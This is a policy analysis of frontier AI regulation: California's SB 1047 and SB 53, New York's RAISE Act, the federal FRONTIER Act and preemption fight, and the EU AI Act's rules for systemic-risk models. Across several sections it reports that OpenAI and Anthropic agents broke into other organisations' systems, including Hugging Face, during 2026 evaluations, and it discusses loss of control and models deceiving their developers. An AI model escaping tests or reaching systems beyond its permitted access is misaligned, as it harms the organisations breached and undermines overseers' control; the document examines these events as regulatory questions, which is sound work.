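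Newsom's objection about smaller models had merit. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold but not the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. That minimum also protected start-ups, so lowering it would have answered Newsom's objection but strengthened Andreessen Horowitz's. Still, the gap is a reason to add rules for small models rather than leave large ones without any.

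His objection about uses is harder to assess, because the best place to regulate depends on the harm. Suppose a bank and a terrorist use the same model. If the bank's mortgage decisions are biased, a rule about high-risk uses is the right response, because the bank knows its own data and customers, while the developer may not know that the bank uses its model for mortgages. A terrorist trying to build a biological weapon would not register his use as high-risk, and federal law already bans such weapons, as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out. The developer is much better placed than any regulator of uses to make the model refuse his requests.

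The harms SB 1047 covered mostly resembled the second case. Some could occur without a user, such as a model committing crimes on its own or escaping during testing. Newsom was right that the bill did nothing about biased mortgage decisions, but it was not meant to, and California could have passed a separate law on those.

Regulating the model would also have cost less than his phrase about "basic functions" suggests. A developer would have had to write one protocol for each model, not one for every product that used it. If the protocol, tests and audits had cost $5 million a year, that would have been 5% of the $100 million minimum training cost.

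### Whether ordinary liability is enough

To win a negligence case against an AI developer, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Wiener tried to reassure start-ups by arguing that existing law was already much broader than his bill, because it applied to models of every size and let any injured person sue. If he was right, that raises the question of why the bill was needed.

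One answer is that negligence is hard to prove. If someone releases a virus after consulting three chatbots and a textbook, a court may never find out which of them made the difference. Courts also have little established practice to compare a developer's conduct with. The bill would have helped with both problems by requiring developers to keep detailed records of their tests and publish their protocols. It would also have required courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was worse than those of comparable companies. However, if every company had a weak protocol, that comparison would have favoured them all.

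Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary because existing law already covered many of the risks. But the laws it cited punish the attacker. In its letter, the firm also described developers' existing liability as limited, because contracts often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That rule would not stop a bystander who caught an engineered virus from suing for negligence, because the bystander has a physical injury and no contract with the developer.

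Damages can also exceed everything a developer owns, in which case lawyers call the developer judgment-proof. Suppose a $100 million precaution reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. It prevents $1 billion of expected damage, so it is well worth the cost. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves the developer only $50 million on average. The developer therefore has a financial reason not to take it.

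Fines and damages under SB 1047 would not have solved this, because a bankrupt company cannot pay the attorney general either. The parts of the bill that applied before any harm occurred, such as the audits and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model, were better suited to the problem. The August amendments limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, which weakened enforcement where ordinary liability was already weak.

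### Compulsory insurance

A government could instead make developers buy insurance. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, examines this option in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. But insurance also makes customers less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect, which economists call moral hazard, and it does not always do so. Critics cite insurers that undercharged to attract customers or encouraged them to hide information.

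Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because market pressure does little to prevent them. He would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to care about their safety. He would not let a developer use an insurer it alone owns, because the risk would stay with the developer. He doubts that a suitable insurer would appear without a legal requirement.

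Insurance would reduce the judgment-proof problem but not remove it. If the mutual could pay $100 billion, the other $900 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be uninsured. Like forecasters, the mutual would have no past AI catastrophes to learn from when it set its prices. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so it has less reason to demand precautions if negligence is hard to prove. Trout finds that insurance works best alongside no-fault liability, under which victims must prove that the model caused the harm but not that anyone was careless.

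Compulsory insurance could therefore supplement safety duties but is a poor replacement for them. Insurers would also need the kind of information SB 1047 would have produced, such as test records, audits and incident reports.

### What the case can show

The bill never took effect, so it cannot show whether such a law prevents disasters or drives companies away. It is better evidence of how the dispute affects legislation. According to Brookings, false claims that developers would have to prove a model safe probably helped to remove the "reasonable assurance" standard. The concessions did not win over the opposition. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to Fortune (2024), but approved the weaker final version by only 30 to 9, according to Tech Policy Press. Lobbying intensified between the two votes, so the narrower margin does not show that the amendments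 themselves reduced support.

OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. If SB 1047 had been law, its ban on unreasonably risky uses might not have applied, because it exempted "reasonable evaluation", but its duties to secure the model and report incidents could have.

The predictions about the damage SB 1047 would have done are easier to test, because California and New York have since passed narrower laws. If frontier developers leave those states or stop releasing open models because of these laws, SB 1047 would probably have done at least as much damage. If they stay and keep releasing open models, that would be only partial evidence against the gloomier predictions, because SB 1047 demanded more.

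## State disclosure laws and the dispute over federal preemption

On September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same senator. The new law, SB 53, mostly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report safety incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws, and Congress is debating whether a federal law should replace the state laws.

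### What the states require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, protect their model weights and decide whether to release a model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

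Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

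SB 53 does not set a standard of safety, so a developer can comply by following its own weak framework. The developer can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 1047, by contrast, would have banned the release of an unreasonably risky model.

New York's legislature first passed a bill closer to SB 1047. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which Salib defended, required developers that spent at least $100 million on training to take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks of disaster, or face penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department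 of Financial Services, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026 to make developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that lawyers at DLA Piper thought the first draft of the main federal proposal drew on all three states' laws.

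### SB 53 in its first year

Developers' frameworks are public, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies do. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep such a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied any breach, calling the framework's wording ambiguous and saying the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

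Without OpenAI's published framework, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for its accusation. But OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, and a company has little reason to write such rules precisely. The Midas Project also could not sue, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

The public knows even less about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services keeps the reports confidential and does not have to produce its first anonymised summary until 2027. The summary may leave out some of the most informative cases, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was physically hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that increases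 catastrophic risk, but that clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception. SB 53 does not clearly cover near misses, as a law meant to give early warning should.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and co-authors including Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan argued in Science in 2025 that governments should base AI policy on evidence about what models do and which safeguards work. They also wanted policies that produce evidence, such as protection for independent researchers and monitoring of models after release. Opponents of regulation often take the idea of evidence-based policy further than the paper did and say that governments should not restrict AI until someone has demonstrated the harm.

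Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued against the stronger demand in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They pointed out that tobacco companies spent decades asking for more proof that smoking was dangerous, while the companies' own research suggested that it was. AI companies likewise control much of the evidence about their models. If a government waits for proof but lets the companies decide what to publish, it may wait until people have been harmed. Casper and his co-authors therefore wanted the first AI laws to help governments find and study the risks, through measures such as model registration, incident reports and outside assessments.

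The tobacco comparison is a good warning about who holds the evidence. It is a weaker guide to the size of the danger, because there has been no AI catastrophe whose victims could be counted, as doctors could count the smokers who died of lung cancer.

The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, led by Li and two colleagues, published its report in June 2025. The report recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and SB 53 adopted much of this. It also held that well-founded predictions can count as evidence alongside observed harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project attacked the report's "anticipatory governance", meaning regulation based on harms that people expect but have not yet seen.

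Mueller's objection is serious, because AI has no equivalent of nuclear physics. But it applies mainly to laws that forbid something because of a prediction, and incident reports describe events that have already happened. If developers reported 20 losses of control next year and ordinary security measures stopped all of them, sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now. If several of the models involved reached other companies' computers, the case for stricter rules would be stronger.

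People who disagree about the danger can therefore both support SB 53, provided that it costs little.

### What the duties cost

Opponents of state AI laws cite costs in the billions, but most of their estimates concern laws other than disclosure laws. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output under SB 205, a law on algorithmic discrimination. The American Enterprise Institute's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* estimates that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost between billions and "low trillions" of dollars over ten years. That bill's definitions were so broad that, according to a state agency, it might have covered Excel workbooks.

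Another figure, a range of $4 billion to $177 billion, matches two ten-year totals in Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Both are for amendments to California's consumer privacy law, which covers up to 52,326 businesses. The lower total uses the state's estimate that a business would need 120 hours in the first year to assess the privacy risks of its data processing. For the higher total, Rinehart asked the chatbot Grok to imagine it was a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to follow new rules on automated decisions. He calls all these estimates "heroic" and treats the chatbots' answers as a check on official figures, not a replacement for them.

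His totals also appear to be about nine times too high. His highest estimate for the risk assessments is 580 hours in the first year and 240 hours in each later year, or 2,740 hours over ten years. At the official wage of $56.40 an hour, that comes to about $8.1 billion for all 52,326 businesses, but Rinehart gives $74.1 billion. His version of the official figures has the same problem. $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each of the next nine add up to at most $765 million, not $7 billion. He seems to have counted the ten-year total again for each of the ten years. Without that mistake, the range would be roughly $0.5 billion to $19 billion, and these costs would still have almost nothing to do with frontier models.

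The same article has much more relevant figures on the Commerce Department's proposal, under President Biden's executive order, that frontier developers report to it every quarter. The department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for an industry of no more than 15 companies. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, that is about $500,000 a year. Trade groups called the estimate far too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

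Even the top figure comes to only about $12 million a year for 15 companies. That is about $800,000 each, or 0.16% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million. To justify the total cost, the reports would need to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by only one in 80,000, though they can't reduce it unless someone acts on them.

Outside audits would cost more. If they raised the cost to $10 million per company, the total would be $150 million a year, and the reduction in risk would have to be about one in 6,700. Whether audits achieve that depends on how good the auditors are, which nobody has measured.

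Compliance may also get cheaper. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI will take over some of the paperwork, and suggests passing laws that take effect only once AI can do most of it. Delaying laws this way could help with privacy rules that cover thousands of small businesses, but it is a poor fit for frontier safety, because by then the models may already be as dangerous as the legislators feared.

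### Attempts to override state laws

The industry mainly objects to having to follow many different laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. Very little of the estimated savings could come from repealing SB 53, which affects only a few developers.

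On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so a senator could have voted to remove it and still support preemption as part of a better deal. Supporters of preemption then tried to add it to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

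President Trump next tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge them in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but the administration can also press legislators not to pass one. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, had the same 10^26 threshold and 15-day reporting deadline as SB 53. It had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

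### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have combined federal duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the freeze. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, rejecting "any attempt to tie the hands of states" that protect workers. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills, as Saxena (2026) describes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On July 23 they introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

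The table compares SB 53 with the introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Who must publish and follow a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
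| Outside audits | None | Yearly, plus an assessment at least every six months for the very largest developers |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it kills or injures someone | Always reportable |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in this bill |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

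In most respects the federal bill is stricter. A developer that sent an incident report 30 days late would risk a penalty of up to $30 million instead of $1 million. Erin Houchin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, referred to OpenAI's July incident when she said such events should not "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident.

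The six-monthly assessments would cover companies with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. An auditor licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that its models' expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is a better test than whether the company followed its own framework, because a company could pass that test with a weak framework. But the auditor would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If a catastrophe did happen, the auditor could lose its licence but could be sued only for wilful misconduct.

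Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use in an emergency. The company could ask for a hearing within ten days, and officials could not use any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI had called for legislation partly because the government had improvised a heavy-handed response to an earlier problem without giving the affected company due process.

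Most of the dispute is about Section 9, which would forbid states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsors do not explain whether existing duties, such as those in SB 53, count as new. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and apply general laws such as those on negligence. This version drops the June draft's three-year limit, so the ban would be permanent. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's objection that "three years is a lifetime in AI", which applies even more strongly to a permanent ban.

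Section 9 would also protect anyone who builds an AI model from the state duties, while the federal duties that replace them would apply only above 10^26 FLOP. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP that turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the company would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and no state could make it publish a safety plan or report an incident. The Commerce Department could not extend the federal duties to that model, because the bill would let it raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model, more dangerous models will fall below the threshold.

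### Whether developers need a single rulebook

Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, argues that differing state requirements are especially hard on small companies and may drive some services out of a state. His best example comes from online safety laws. Some of these laws require a website to check users' ages but limit the personal information it can collect to do so, and a company may be unable to meet both requirements.

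Frontier safety laws have not yet created that kind of conflict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. In 2025, when no state had such a law, Salib predicted that states would probably copy a good law from one another instead of writing incompatible ones. New York's amendments support his prediction. He also argued that Congress could wait and override state laws if they did conflict. Companies would by then have spent money complying with the laws that Congress overrode, but that loss is smaller than the harm of blocking useful laws in advance.

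Audits are a better reason for a single rule. If ten states each licensed their own auditors, a developer might have to open its systems to ten teams asking much the same questions, and each team would be another possible source of leaks. Congress could prevent this by making states accept one federally licensed audit, while still letting them require faster incident reports or cover smaller models.

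On November 19, Trahan moved in that direction with an outline of a revised bill, though she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The outline turns Section 9 into "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. A floor would address the complaint by Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", but it would give the industry much less of the uniformity it wants. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggests that Congress could narrow the difference by matching the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could resolve any direct conflicts under existing law.

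### Money on both sides

Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national AI framework and opposes stricter state laws, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta committed about $65 million to its own groups working on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures predate the main midterm campaign.

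Safety advocates also have philanthropic money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million at the time. That sum is not directly comparable with the campaign money, because the institute can spend it over many years and on research as well as advocacy.

Almost everyone funding the campaigns over preemption has a stake in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Anthropic would have to obey the laws it supports, but it might also benefit if they burden its rivals more. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found Public First, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the preemption clause in the June draft.

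These interests are a good reason to check a group's claims but a poor reason to reject them. Rinehart's totals are too high because of an apparent arithmetic mistake, regardless of who paid his salary. Anyone can confirm the gap in Section 9 by reading the bill. Funding matters more when outsiders cannot check a claim, such as a company's description of unpublished tests of its own model. Disclosure laws reduce the number of such claims.

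### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than safety frameworks, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center earlier in the year measured support for regulation more directly, and found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

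The FRONTIER Act will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised version without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

Democrats could pass such a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. In March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", by which it did not mean a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force.

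States can act without waiting for Congress. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

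## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, agreed in 2024, applies in all 27 member countries, while American legislators are still arguing over whether one federal law should replace the state laws. The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American developers. Among general-purpose models, it regulates those with "systemic risk" most heavily, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such risk.

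### What developers have to do

Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most capable models and could do widespread damage to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the examples of chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. California's SB 53 counts only deaths, serious injuries and financial damage.

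Article 55 of the Act, which appears in full in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives the developers of these models four duties:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the model
- report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers
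- protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

A developer has to notify the Commission about such a model but does not need permission to release it, so this is not licensing. The Act is still stricter than SB 53, which sets no standard of safety. Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risks, though it does not say by how much.

The Code of Practice of July 2025 adds some detail to the rules. It is voluntary, and 13 independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two chapters cover transparency and copyright. Under the third, on safety and security, developers of models with systemic risk should set up a process for finding and reducing dangers before they cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology,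 says that developers of very capable models must also have outside experts test the models and must keep monitoring them after release.

A developer that signs the Code and follows it has a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that does not sign has to show this by other means. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

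Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Outlook Business (2025) reports that it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. At least one major developer therefore objected to the EU's rules but not to the part on catastrophic risk.

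### The influence of safety advocates

Members of the AI safety community helped to write the code of practice's safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists nine chairs and vice-chairs for that chapter. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 pause letter, was one of the three chairs. Markus Anderljung, one of the researchers who defended regulating developers as well as users, was a vice-chair. The Future of Life Institute had also supported the AI Act itself.

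They also have influence over enforcement. Bengio sits on the Scientific Panel, 60 experts who advise the AI Office. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes. The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

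Critics who worry about regulatory capture usually mean capture by industry, but they could reasonably ask whether advocates have too much influence here. Developers also had a say. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The reduction does not prove that the experts weakened the Code, since they may have merged some commitments, but most of the leading American developers found the result acceptable enough to sign.

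Some advocates think the Code relies too heavily on trusting developers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three safety groups and several allies point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion of annual revenue could therefore be fined €300 million, whereas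 the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which is easy to misread as optional. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a company does not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, such as a chatbot built on a model. But when the request is about the underlying general-purpose model, the developer "shall supply the information requested", under the European Commission's *Article 91*.

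One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so the first round of enforcement concerned copyright at least as much as catastrophic risk.

The AI Office then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On November 6 the AI Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes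 com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overview and had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Her account supports giving regulators the power to ask follow-up questions, because incident reports alone had not given the Commission a full picture. It also shows a limit to that power, since a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

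By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected it to open proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

OpenAI and Anthropic may not have broken the Act at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this puts testing out of the Act's reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, also say that it does not cover testing, and argue that this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans.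 Will they?*

The Commission disagrees, but its officials describe the law differently from one another. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says the Commission can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market. Another official, cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they take effect once a model escapes and affects the market.

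The Commission can point out that Article 55 covers risks from the "development" of a model, but the article binds only the developers of general-purpose models, and the definition of those excludes unreleased research models. The Commission would have a better case if the model was already on sale when it escaped from a test. Kaplan complained about the Code, not this exemption, but the Commission's difficulty explaining the exemption makes his general complaint about legal uncertainty more credible.

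The AI Office may also be too small to win such disputes. It has about 125 staff. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### What the Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law postponed the rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, but not the separate rules for frontier models.

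| | Models with systemic risk | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The model's training compute or capabilities | What people use the system for |
| Who has the duties | The model's developer | Companies that build or use the system |
| Original start date | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | August 2, 2026, or August 2, 2027 for AI inside regulated products |
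| Start date after the Omnibus | Unchanged | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products |

In its proposal, the European Commission justified the delay by saying that consultations had revealed problems that could "jeopardise the effective entry into application of key provisions". It originally wanted the length of the delay to depend on when technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare. Without a delay, companies might have had to obey the high-risk rules before the standards explaining how to comply were finished.

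Critics who said the high-risk rules were not ready were therefore right. The delay does not show that the burdens of those rules outweigh their benefits, nor is it evidence against the rules for frontier models. The Omnibus even expanded the AI Office's enforcement role for some AI systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). However, the rules for general-purpose models were almost not ready in time either. The Code appeared only about three weeks before the duties took effect, so the year without enforcement gave developers time they would otherwise have lacked.

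### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

The best closed models are American and several of the best open ones are Chinese. Opponents of the AI Act often say Europe has regulated itself out of the competition. Meta said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and Google voiced concern about innovation even as it agreed to sign the Code, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

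Article 55 could hold Europe back by costing companies too much, keeping foreign models out, or discouraging investors. The burden of the cost depends greatly on the company's size. The $10 million a year assumed earlier for American audits would barely matter to OpenAI, but it is more than three times what a start-up might spend on training a model just above the threshold.

The critics' argument is therefore stronger for Europe's future challengers than for OpenAI. The extra cost would be lower for a company that already publishes a safety framework and reports incidents under SB 53, because it could reuse much of that work. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports an official's remark that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information.

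A model's late arrival in Europe is a reason to oppose Article 55 only if Article 55 caused the delay. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, but The New Indian Express attributes the wait to American export-control orders. Repealing the AI Act would not have shortened it. If a company held back a product because of European privacy or competition law, that would be a reason to reconsider those laws rather than Article 55.

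### What the GDPR can and cannot tell us

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, is the most useful precedent for judging how the AI Act might affect innovation, because economists have been able to study its effects since it took effect in 2018. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined apps leaving the market, and Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman examined venture investment. Opponents of the AI Act can reasonably cite this research, but both kinds of evidence need careful reading.

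The number of apps that disappear does not by itself measure the loss to users. If a law removes 100 apps and 90 of them had almost no users, the public loses much less than the count suggests. It loses much more if one of the 100 would have become as widely used as WhatsApp.

Comparing investment in European and American start-ups helps separate the law's effect from a worldwide slump, but it can overstate Europe's loss. If a fund responds to the law by moving $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two places grows by $20 million, although Europe has lost only $10 million.

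Even if the GDPR seriously harmed small companies, Article 55 would probably not affect them in the same way. The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data about people in Europe, including a student with a free app, and a $50,000 legal bill would end most projects like that. Article 55 applies to a much smaller group of developers, most of which can afford far larger bills.

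The comparison can also understate the harm Article 55 could do if it counts only the developers the article covers. Thousands of European companies build products on a handful of frontier models. If a developer withdrew one of those models from the European market, all the companies that depend on it would suffer, even though the law placed no duties on them.

### Other explanations

Article 55's systemic-risk duties cannot have caused much of Europe's present lag, because OpenAI released GPT-4 more than two years before they took effect. The AI Act as a whole could have done some harm earlier, because investors may have anticipated it during the negotiations. But the systemic-risk duties also apply to American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe, which reduces the disadvantage for European developers.

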